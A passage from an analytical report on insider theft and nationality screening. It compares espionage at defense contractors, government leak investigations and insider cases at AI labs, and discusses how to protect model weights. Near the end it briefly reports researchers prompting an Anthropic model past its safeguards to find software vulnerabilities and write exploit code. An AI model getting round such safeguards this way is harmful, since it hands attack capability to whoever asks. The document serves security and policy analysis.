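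Thefts that other controls deterred also leave no court record, whether a locked cabinet discouraged the thief or a background check persuaded them not to apply. It would therefore be unfair to judge nationality screening by its known failures while crediting technical controls with thefts they may have prevented. A proper test would compare similar workplaces with and without a citizenship rule. The espionage datasets don't include rates of theft, and defense contractors can't supply them because they rarely give foreign nationals the same access as citizens.

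The cases do show that screening was not enough. Chung kept taking documents for decades after he passed it, and a company that relied on its citizenship rule to keep out spies would have had no reason to look for him.

### From aerospace to AI labs

AI labs employ many more foreign nationals in sensitive roles than defense contractors do. A citizenship rule at a lab would therefore exclude more potential spies, but also far more innocent people, many of them already doing important work. Contractors built their workforces around the rule from the start, whereas labs would have to remove people from ongoing projects. The selection effect also reverses, because foreign nationals will appear in theft cases at labs partly because they work there. This won't by itself show that they steal more often than citizens.

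An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a network, protects a lab's weights better than it would have protected Boeing's documents, because the weights are a much larger target. Chung collected paper for decades, whereas a thief needs to copy the weights only once. But at 100 kilobytes per scanned page, Chung's 300,000 pages would take up 30 gigabytes, while a weights file may take up two terabytes, about 67 times as much. On a connection capped at 100 megabits per second, copying Chung's pages would take 40 minutes and copying the weights would take 44 hours.

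An AI lab also has less time to find a spy. The FBI watched Mak for about 18 months before arresting him, and his disc was ready to leave the country five days after he copied the files. A slow investigation made sense in aerospace because designs stay useful for decades, so catching a spy prevents years of further losses. At a lab, one theft of the weights could do most of the damage, and by the time an 18-month investigation ended, free models would probably have overtaken the stolen one. Controls that block or delay copying therefore matter more to a lab than the ability to identify the thief later.

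A lab could vet staff without the clearance system by requiring everyone in a sensitive role, whatever their citizenship, to report paid talks abroad, approaches by foreign officials and requests for technical information. Chung had a similar duty but kept meeting Chinese officials, so the lab would have to check some of the reports.

Gowadia's case applies least directly to AI companies. His knowledge of the B-2 was still worth buying 16 years after he left Northrop, because the bomber was still flying and stealth technology had changed slowly. A 16-year-old training method would be worthless to an AI company. A former lab employee is most dangerous in the first months after leaving, when the methods they remember are still ahead of what rivals know.

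## Leaks from secret government programs

After several major leaks from U.S. government programs, inspectors general, congressional staff and a CIA task force investigated in detail why access controls had failed. Court files on spies at defense contractors rarely explain this. Everyone inside the government programs held a clearance, so access controls were the main remaining defense against a disloyal insider.

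| Program and leakers | Control on paper | Absent or unenforced | Time to discovery | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass | Workers learned only what their jobs required | Compartments among scientists, which the director relaxed on purpose | About five years for Fuchs | FBI background checks; less sharing with allies |
| NSA: Edward Snowden | Access limited to job needs; alerts for unusual traffic | A second person's approval for copying data out | 11 months | 40 fixes, including two-person controls; some unfinished in 2016 |
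| CIA: Joshua Schulte | An officially accredited network | Compartments, individual administrator passwords, activity monitoring | About a year | Task force recommended compartments and stricter need-to-know rules |
| Air National Guard: Jack Teixeira | Need-to-know rule; duty to report violations | Enforcement of both; monitoring of printing | 14 months | Discipline for 15 people; unit's mission moved elsewhere |

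### Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, let workers learn only what they needed to know and discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, group leaders could give people access to specific pieces of information, and the library kept a list of who could see secret documents, according to a Department of Energy history.

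J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, relaxed these rules because he thought scientists had to exchange ideas to solve hard problems. He held a weekly colloquium and "insisted that everything could be discussed there," as the physicist Ben Diven recalls in a Nuclear Museum account. Groves objected, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned talk of production schedules and of engineering details at two other sites, even though Los Alamos needed that information.

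Fuchs, a German refugee, had begun spying for the Soviet Union in Britain before he came to Los Alamos with a team of British scientists. According to *Spies*, a history of espionage at the laboratory, he worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives, and gave sketches of the bomb to a Soviet courier. Stricter compartments might have limited what he learned about the rest of the project, but he would still have known about implosion because he worked on it.

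Hall, a physicist, and Greenglass, an Army machinist, were both born in the United States. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) describes another wartime spy, Oscar Seborer, an Army technician whom historians confirmed only in 2019. Technicians were kept out of the colloquium but evidently still learned secrets.

A rule admitting only native-born Americans would have excluded Fuchs but not Hall or Greenglass. Fuchs may have done more damage than the others combined. The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy judged him "by far the most damaging spy," according to Time's *SPIES*. But the same rule would have excluded Hans Bethe, the German-born physicist who led the laboratory's Theoretical Division. Even a rule requiring only citizenship would have excluded Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when his team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor in 1942.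 Fuchs also helped with the implosion design, according to the Nuclear Museum. Foreign-born scientists led some of the most important work, though nobody knows how much longer the bomb would have taken without them.

The laboratory's own controls did not expose Fuchs. His name appeared in a notebook among papers from a Canadian spy case, but he was not arrested until four years later, in 1950. American codebreakers eventually found a report by him in decrypted Soviet cables, and he confessed. Physical checks were also imperfect. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1951) described a scientist, Sanford Simons, who took a small sample of plutonium from Los Alamos as a souvenir.

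Before Fuchs was caught, Congress had already passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which required FBI investigations of people with access to nuclear secrets and cut off most sharing with other countries, including Britain. These changes affected who could enter the program but did little to limit what a cleared scientist could learn.

### Snowden and the two-person rule

Edward Snowden, who was born in North Carolina, maintained computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii as a contractor. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he started copying documents in bulk on July 12, 2012, and removed about 1.5 million. His employer reported him to NSA security on June 5, 2013, after he failed to return from leave. Journalists published the first document the same day.

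The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files, so his copying did not trigger them. He also used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' files, and some colleagues gave him their credentials. One administrator asked about the amount of storage he was using, but Snowden had a plausible work-related explanation.

Vetting failed as well. In 2010 the CIA refused Snowden access to its information because of an entry in a shared clearance database. The NSA had checked the database before the entry appeared and did not learn of the entry at the time. When investigators reviewed his clearance in 2011, they did not speak to his former CIA supervisors, and the only character references were his mother and girlfriend.

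The committee concluded that fairly simple changes would have prevented or greatly reduced the theft, such as requiring a second person whenever someone copied data to a portable device. Committee staff did not interview Snowden, and he and other critics reject the committee's conclusions, as The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports. Much of that dispute concerns his motives and honesty, which matter less here than what the NSA's systems allowed him to do.

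After the leak, the NSA planned 40 security fixes, including two-person access to data centers. Congress separately directed the agency to adopt a two-person rule for its most privileged administrators. The NSA's director wanted all 40 fixes finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. In 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the 40 that were especially important for limiting insiders. The NSA had carried out two effectively and two partially. It had not effectively carried out the other three, which were to monitor privileged users, reduce their number, and reduce the number of people authorized to transfer data.

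Some of the repairs changed little in practice. Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. After the leak, it revoked some people's privileges and made them reapply. It reported that it had reduced the number of privileged users, but the number rose steadily once the new enrollment process began. Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, in rooms that the two-person rule was supposed to protect. NSA managers replied that they had made extensive progress in a short time while the agency's mission kept changing.

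Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA's inspector general had found that some data centers still lacked proper two-person controls. The inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) repeated this finding eight years after Snowden's leak.

### The CIA's hacking tools

In March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools. A federal jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, an American who had developed software for the agency, of stealing them. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history.

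The stolen data came from a network that the CIA's hackers used to develop software. Users shared administrator passwords, and most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments. Users could access old data indefinitely, and the CIA had no effective controls on portable storage devices. Because the network also lacked activity monitoring, investigators could say only that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

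The theft took place in spring 2016, but the CIA did not notice it until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force wrote that if a foreign government had received the files and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss."

The development network met every agency requirement at the time, and the CIA had formally accredited it. The agency already monitored activity on its main office network but largely let the managers of specialized networks decide how to police their own systems. The task force blamed a culture that favored creativity and collaboration over security. It also admitted that the CIA had been slow to adopt safeguards it knew were necessary after leaks at other agencies. It recommended, among other things, stricter need-to-know rules and separate compartments for people, knowledge and tools.

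### Teixeira and the ignored warnings

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He began posting classified information in an online chat group as early as February 2022, according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). FBI agents arrested him on April 13, 2023, and he later pleaded guilty.

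Under the rules, Teixeira was allowed to look only at secrets he needed for his work. He needed access to the network's machines to maintain it, but not to the intelligence reports on them (Defense One, 2023). But many people in his unit believed that anyone with a clearance and an account could read whatever they found. The unit even encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered.

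Colleagues saw Teixeira seeking out intelligence four times between the summer of 2022 and January 2023. After the second incident, when he was taking notes from classified material, they told him to stop and to shred the notes, but nobody checked whether he had shredded them. A month later he discussed classified details at a briefing, and supervisors again ordered him to stop. Security officials heard about his behavior only after the fourth incident, and the account they received left out much of it. The inspector general found that three people had deliberately failed to report what they knew. Unit members feared that security officials might "overreact." Full reporting could have shortened the leak by several months.

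Night shifts gave Teixeira further opportunities. Three people looked after the facility when no intelligence missions were under way, and each might work alone for hours. Nobody monitored what they printed. Investigators had found some negative information during his background check but, following normal practice, did not pass it to his unit.

The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people and relieved the wing's commander, and the Air Force moved the unit's mission to other organizations (MPR News, *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members*, 2023). Punishing supervisors may encourage others to report warning signs, but it does not stop a technician from opening intelligence reports.

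### Missing controls or failing organizations

These cases can support the view that technical controls work and that the agencies did not apply them. The best evidence comes from the CIA, whose development network had a "Gold" folder with the final versions of all the tools. This folder was better protected than the data that leaked. The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, so the thief had probably taken only less valuable files from the same network. The task force also noted that the folder's size made it harder to export. It took up several terabytes, about as much as a frontier model's weights. But the conclusion rests partly on what WikiLeaks had not published, and we can't separate the effect of the folder's protection from the effect of its size.

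In 2013 Snowden moved to a new job at another NSA building, where his computer lacked a weakness he had been exploiting. The safer computer stopped him from copying at that desk, but he drove back to his old one after hours and continued there. This is a reason to doubt the committee's claim that a few simple fixes might have stopped him altogether. Investigators can name the control that would have blocked the method a thief used, but the thief might have found another method.

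A more pessimistic view is that organizations reliably fail to apply such controls, so a lab should not count on them. The CIA theft happened almost three years after Snowden's leak showed the danger. Some of Snowden's documents came from JWICS, a top-secret network that many agencies share. Nine years later, Teixeira was reading reports on it that he didn't need for his job. The NSA was still struggling with two-person controls after a major leak, a deadline and orders from Congress.

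Like the contractors' court files, leak inquiries don't cover the thefts that controls prevented. The NSA's routine inspections are better evidence because inspectors visit sites whether or not anything has leaked. They inspected 57 sites between August 2014 and December 2020 and found many of the same problems at several of them. The public summary doesn't give the number of sites that lacked two-person controls, so it supports the claim that sites often lacked them, but not that they consistently did.

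In the three modern cases, people neglected controls partly because controls slow down work. AI labs are under similar pressure to move quickly. Controls that depend on daily effort, such as questioning a colleague's need to know, seem especially likely to lapse. A hardware limit on outgoing data may last longer because somebody has to act to remove it, but none of these agencies is a test of that.

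Neglect is especially harmful when a thief can choose where to steal. Suppose ten servers hold copies of the weights, and the controls on each have an independent 90 percent chance of working. The chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so a thief who can find any gap has about a 65 percent chance of success. With two servers, the thief's chance falls to 19 percent.

Even so, a control can be unreliable and still do more than a citizenship rule. In the invented laboratory with 5.9 expected spies, barring Chinese nationals left 2.9, while limiting access to 50 random employees left 0.059 with access to the weights. Let *p* be the chance that the lab fails to enforce the limit, in which case all 5.9 have access. The limit is better than the bar as long as

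5.9*p* + 0.059(1 − *p*) < 2.9

which means that *p* must be below about 49 percent. If the lab cares only about the chance that at least one spy has access, the limit is better unless *p* exceeds about 94 percent. This comparison assumes that the lab enforces the bar perfectly, which is roughly fair, because checking citizenship is much easier than running a secure network.

Deciding between the two views would require two separate measurements. Unannounced inspections of randomly chosen systems, repeated over several years, would show how often controls are in place. If most controls were still missing after managers had money, deadlines and penalties for failure, the pessimistic view would be right. To measure how well controls work when they are in place, testers with an ordinary employee's access would try to steal a harmless file the size of the weights, both from systems with working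 controls and from similar systems without them. AI labs could run these tests now and let an outside auditor publish the success rates without revealing the methods.

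## Insider cases at AI companies

Insiders at AI companies have also been prosecuted or sued. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI until October 2026, has pleaded not guilty to hiding a recorder in a conference room and is awaiting trial. xAI has sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking files before a planned move to OpenAI. The accusations against Alfozan and Li are unproven, and none of the three cases is about stolen model weights.

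### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centers where the company trains AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The trade secrets in the indictment concerned Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. A rival could use this information to train its own models more cheaply.

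Limits on access did not stop Ding, because his job gave him access to confidential information about these systems. Google also monitored data leaving its network. According to the indictment, Ding avoided immediate detection by pasting text from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. An egress limit would hardly have slowed him, since 2,000 pages at 100 kilobytes each come to 200 megabytes, which takes less than half an hour to send at one megabit per second.

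While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google did not discover the first uploads for about 19 months. According to the indictment, the company detected a new upload that Ding had made from China in early December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Later that month he downloaded the stolen files to his personal computer and resigned. Google suspended his access after learning that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It searched his past network activity only after that, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. It also found that a colleague had been scanning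 Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China.

Monitoring gave Google a chance to catch Ding before he resigned, but he offered a plausible explanation, as Snowden did when a colleague asked about his use of storage. If Google had then searched Ding's earlier uploads, it might have exposed him three weeks sooner.

The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade secret theft. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, while ordinary trade secret theft can benefit anyone other than the owner. On August 20, 2026, a judge threw out part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew of or intended a benefit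 to the Chinese government (ChinaTechNews, *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case*, 2026). The theft convictions stand. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

Each theft count carries a maximum of ten years in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities connected to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that runs programs for startups. The law behind the sanctions covers foreign companies that benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets, whether or not a foreign government is involved.

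Ding's case supports nationality screening better than the other two do. A rule barring Chinese nationals would have kept him away from the files, and his ties to China helped him profit from them. He sought investors there and applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government. But after the August ruling, the case looks more like theft by an entrepreneur than an intelligence operation. Checking all staff for outside employment might also have caught him, since he was running another company while working at Google.

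### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

Alfozan is presumed innocent. The account of what he did comes from prosecutors, the FBI and OpenAI, and no court has tested it at trial.

Alfozan is a Saudi citizen who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked at Meta before joining OpenAI in July 2025. In mid-August 2026, he allegedly asked an internal AI assistant which meeting rooms could hold six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. The FBI's affidavit also describes requests to a chatbot between September 24 and 30 for help building an encrypted audio recorder. The requests came from an account linked to his wife, but prosecutors believe Alfozan was using it, according to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged his wife in the complaint.

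Prosecutors say that on or about September 28, Alfozan plugged a recorder wrapped in toilet paper into a USB port behind the conference room's television. OpenAI staff found it on September 30. The company then put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television on October 5. That day he also left a bag in a printer room, and security staff found a second recording board in it. FBI agents arrested him on October 9, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket.

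According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments and business partners. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. If the allegations are true, these restrictions did not keep him out. The room had no camera when the recorder was installed. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed him nearby on ten days in September by Gioino's count, or on half a dozen occasions according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The footage became useful only after someone found the device.

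Nobody has publicly shown that the recorder captured a conversation. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files. The company said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

A recorder with its own memory card would bypass most of the controls that protect weights. It doesn't need the company's network, so it leaves no trace in download logs and isn't affected by egress limits. Locked doors, cameras and regular searches for hidden devices are more relevant. Compartmentalization also has to cover meeting rooms, because executives may discuss several compartments in one meeting.

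#### The charge and the Saudi connection

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They had not charged him with espionage by late November, although officials had described the arrest as a matter of national security.

Prosecutors' evidence of foreign ties emerged mainly in the dispute over bail. They said Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). The Saudi consulate had offered to help pay for his release. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* also reports an allegation that a Saudi military official bought the tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave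 the country.

The defense disputes what these facts mean. Alfozan's lawyer said that the official was a brother-in-law of Alfozan's wife and that she had left because of a visa problem, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to the defense, his own one-way ticket was prepaid. Foreign-born engineers also commonly receive job offers from home, and receiving one is not a crime. If Alfozan did plant the recorder, he could have done so for a government, a future employer or reasons of his own. The complaint does not explain what he wanted to do with any recordings.

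Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on October 19 because of concerns about his Saudi ties. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6. Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that on November 17 Judge Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's case, set the trial for January 20, 2027.

On November 24, Tse reversed course and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defense said prosecutors had admitted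 finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, and prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume their investigation was complete.

#### What his green card meant

*An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alfozan had a green card, and Gioino dates his legal residency to September 2020. The green card made him a U.S. person, so the deemed-export rules did not cover him and OpenAI could have shown him export-controlled technology in San Francisco without a license. Taking it to Saudi Arabia would have been an ordinary export, for which he might have needed a license.

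OpenAI also could not ordinarily have rejected him for lacking citizenship. He had been a legal resident for less than five years when it hired him, so he would still have been a "protected individual" under employment law.

Individual vetting could have examined things his immigration status did not reveal. While working in Silicon Valley, he was a part-time partner in a venture capital fund that aims to develop the Middle East's technology sector. An investigator could have asked about that work and about any approaches from foreign officials. The answers might have been innocent. The alleged contacts with the royal also continued after OpenAI hired him, so a single check before he started would have missed some of them.

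### Xuechen Li and xAI

Li is accused of stealing confidential files for an American competitor. xAI sued him in federal court in California in August 2025. According to its complaint, Li helped develop the company's Grok models, sold about $7 million of xAI stock and accepted a job at OpenAI. On July 25, shortly before resigning, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system. xAI says he then renamed and compressed files and deleted records to hide the copying.

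xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, 17 days after it happened, while reviewing logs. According to the complaint, Li admitted at a meeting a few days later that he had taken files. Role-based access would probably not have prevented this, because Li worked on the technology he allegedly took. Blocking transfers to personal storage might have. The logs at least allowed xAI to go to court quickly.

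In September 2025, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI and ordered him to hand over devices and accounts for inspection. The order was meant to prevent harm while the case continued and did not decide whether xAI's allegations were true. The suit had not reached trial by early 2026.

xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting xAI employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that it said too little about misconduct by OpenAI itself. An employee can take files to improve their prospects at a new company without the new company asking for them or ever using them.

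Li's citizenship does not affect the legal claim, and the alleged beneficiary is based in San Francisco. A company that watched only for transfers to foreign buyers would miss this kind of theft, which Kim's data on prosecutions suggest is common.

### Comparing the cases

| | Ding, Google | Alfozan, OpenAI | Li, xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Designs and software for AI supercomputers | Conversations about research and strategy (alleged target) | Confidential files on AI models (alleged) |
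| Status | Chinese citizen | Saudi citizen with a green card | Not relevant to the claim |
| Beneficiary | His own startup in China | Not identified in the complaint | OpenAI, according to xAI; OpenAI denies wrongdoing |
| Time from first known act to discovery | About 19 months | About two days | 17 days, according to xAI |
| How the company found out | Alert about a later upload, news of an investor pitch, then a search of old logs | Staff found the recorder; cameras pointed to a suspect | Review of logs |
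| Outcome so far | Theft convictions upheld, espionage convictions overturned; appeal | Not guilty plea; free on bond; trial set for January 2027 | Temporary order in 2025, with no finding on the allegations |

All three cases involve research secrets or other confidential plans. In two of them, the person's job already gave him access to the kind of information at issue. Narrower roles could have reduced what each person could access, but the people who build a supercomputer or a model have to know how it works.

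The companies also found the evidence themselves, unlike the defense contractors, whose spies were discovered through tips, other investigations or luck. AI companies may monitor better than aerospace firms did in the 1980s, but these three cases cannot show how often monitoring succeeds, because trade secrets cases are most likely to reach court when the company discovers the evidence itself.

Three cases would be too few to show how much citizenship predicts theft at AI labs, even if all the allegations were true. Barring everyone without U.S. citizenship would have excluded both Ding and Alfozan. The deemed-export rules would not have covered Alfozan, and they would have covered Ding only if he lacked a green card and the technology needed a license for China.

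Allegations of foreign spying have also held up less well than the evidence of what people did. Of Ding's convictions for theft and espionage, only those for theft survived. Prosecutors say they have video of Alfozan checking the hiding place, but they have not charged him with working for Saudi Arabia. A company deciding whom to investigate would do better to look for unusual copying or visits to restricted rooms than to guess which government an employee might serve.

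### The public record on stolen weights

No insider at a frontier AI company is publicly known to have stolen the company's model weights. The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed theft of such weights by anyone up to December 2025, and none of the three cases is known to involve one.

Weights have also leaked after developers gave copies to outsiders. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with outside researchers. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's most protected servers. The Mistral file was a compressed version, so an egress limit based on the full-size model would have been too loose.

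The lack of known thefts would be reassuring if thefts nearly always became public. If each theft independently has a probability *d* of becoming public, the probability that none of *n* thefts is publicly known is (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

| Chance that a theft becomes public | No known case after 1 theft | After 3 thefts | After 10 thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
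| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | Nearly zero |

If only a tenth of thefts become public, three could have happened and the public would probably know of none. The chance of hearing about none would fall below 5 percent only with 29 or more thefts. If nine in ten become public, even two unknown thefts would be surprising.

Nobody knows which row is right, but there are reasons to think the chance of exposure is well below 90 percent. The CIA learned that it had lost its hacking tools only because WikiLeaks announced it. A government that stole weights could run the model privately and say nothing, and a company that discovered the theft might keep quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation. But weights files are large enough that transferring them could attract attention, and a thief who sold copies would risk a leak.

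The record therefore makes many conspicuous thefts unlikely, but a few quiet ones remain plausible. It also provides little evidence that either nationality screening or technical controls have prevented theft. Frontier labs have employed many foreign nationals without any general rule keeping them away from weights, so a citizenship rule cannot explain the absence of known thefts. Technical controls might explain it, but so might a lack of serious attempts. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many attempts the controls had blocked, which labs do not publish.

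Mensch said the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer identify its own model. Watermarks and other ways of recognizing stolen copies can help a company trace weights that someone posts online, but not weights that a thief keeps on a private server.

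## Federal action in 2026 over foreign nationals at Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its foreign employees away from its models, the first federal order of this kind at a frontier lab. The order lasted 18 days and is the closest thing yet to a trial of nationality screening at such a lab. Three months earlier, a Pentagon official had argued in court that Anthropic's Chinese employees made its products riskier for the military, though the Pentagon did not restrict what those employees could do.

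### The Pentagon's argument about Chinese staff

The argument grew out of a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's model Claude, described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic sued on March 9.

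Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, defended the designation in a March 17 declaration. JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks* quotes him as writing that Anthropic employs "a large number of foreign nationals," many of them from China. He argued that this increases the risk from adversaries if those employees comply with China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese citizens and organizations to support state intelligence work.

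Michael accepted that other AI labs working with the Pentagon may face similar risks, but wrote that their strong security practices and record of trustworthy behavior reduce the danger. He called Anthropic's case "different" because he thought its leaders meant to stop the military from doing things the law allows.

If Chinese employees at other labs are an acceptable risk, then Anthropic stands out because Michael distrusts its leaders, not because of its staff's nationality. A company's refusal to allow autonomous weapons is also poor evidence of whether an engineer would steal or sabotage a model. Trust in management still matters somewhat, because a customer that cannot inspect a company's internal controls depends on the company's managers to enforce them and report failures.

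The National Intelligence Law sets out what the Chinese government may demand, but it does not show how many engineers in California would comply. China cannot enforce the law there, though it could put pressure on the engineers' relatives in China. The law also applies to Chinese citizens who hold U.S. green cards, but American export rules treat them like U.S. citizens and so do not address any risk from their legal duty to China.

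Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, responded in his own declaration. According to AIChief, he said that Anthropic's personnel undergo government security clearance vetting and that, to his knowledge, no other AI company has had cleared staff develop its models. But clearances normally require citizenship, so his statement about vetting cannot apply to the Chinese nationals Michael had in mind. At most, it reassures the Pentagon about the people who build its versions of Claude.

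Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly in Anthropic's favor on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She cited Michael's March 17 declaration on other points but never discussed his claim about foreign employees. In summarizing the four-page memo behind the designation, she mentioned possible backdoors and Anthropic's hostility in the press, but not its workforce. She concluded that "trust" was the only factor the government relied on that was unique to Anthropic.

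Some undisputed facts in her order are indirectly relevant to the claim. A Pentagon agency had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic cannot access or change a model once the military has deployed it, and the military and its cloud providers test each new model first. An employee of any nationality would therefore struggle to sabotage Claude during an operation. None of this makes it harder to steal weights from Anthropic's own servers, a risk that was not at issue in the case.

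### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license to give any foreign person access; Anthropic shuts off both models for all customers |
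| June 16 | Bloomberg publishes the Commerce Department's letter |
| June 23 | A customer sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Newstimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story, Anthropic needed a license before sending either model anywhere in the world or releasing it to any "foreign person." The requirement covered deemed exports, so it applied to the company's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

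The reported cause was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not a theft. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. The administration believed Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

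Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks asked officials the week before the order to consider how to protect model weights from China. But a safeguard bypass prompted the order, so it gives little indication of whether the government thought Anthropic's foreign employees might steal weights.

A nationality rule is also a poor remedy for a bypass, because the technique works equally well for an American criminal. Anthropic fixed the problem by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and more help with testing. In its account of the settlement, Anthropic mentions no change in whom it employs or how it vets them.

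### The legal basis

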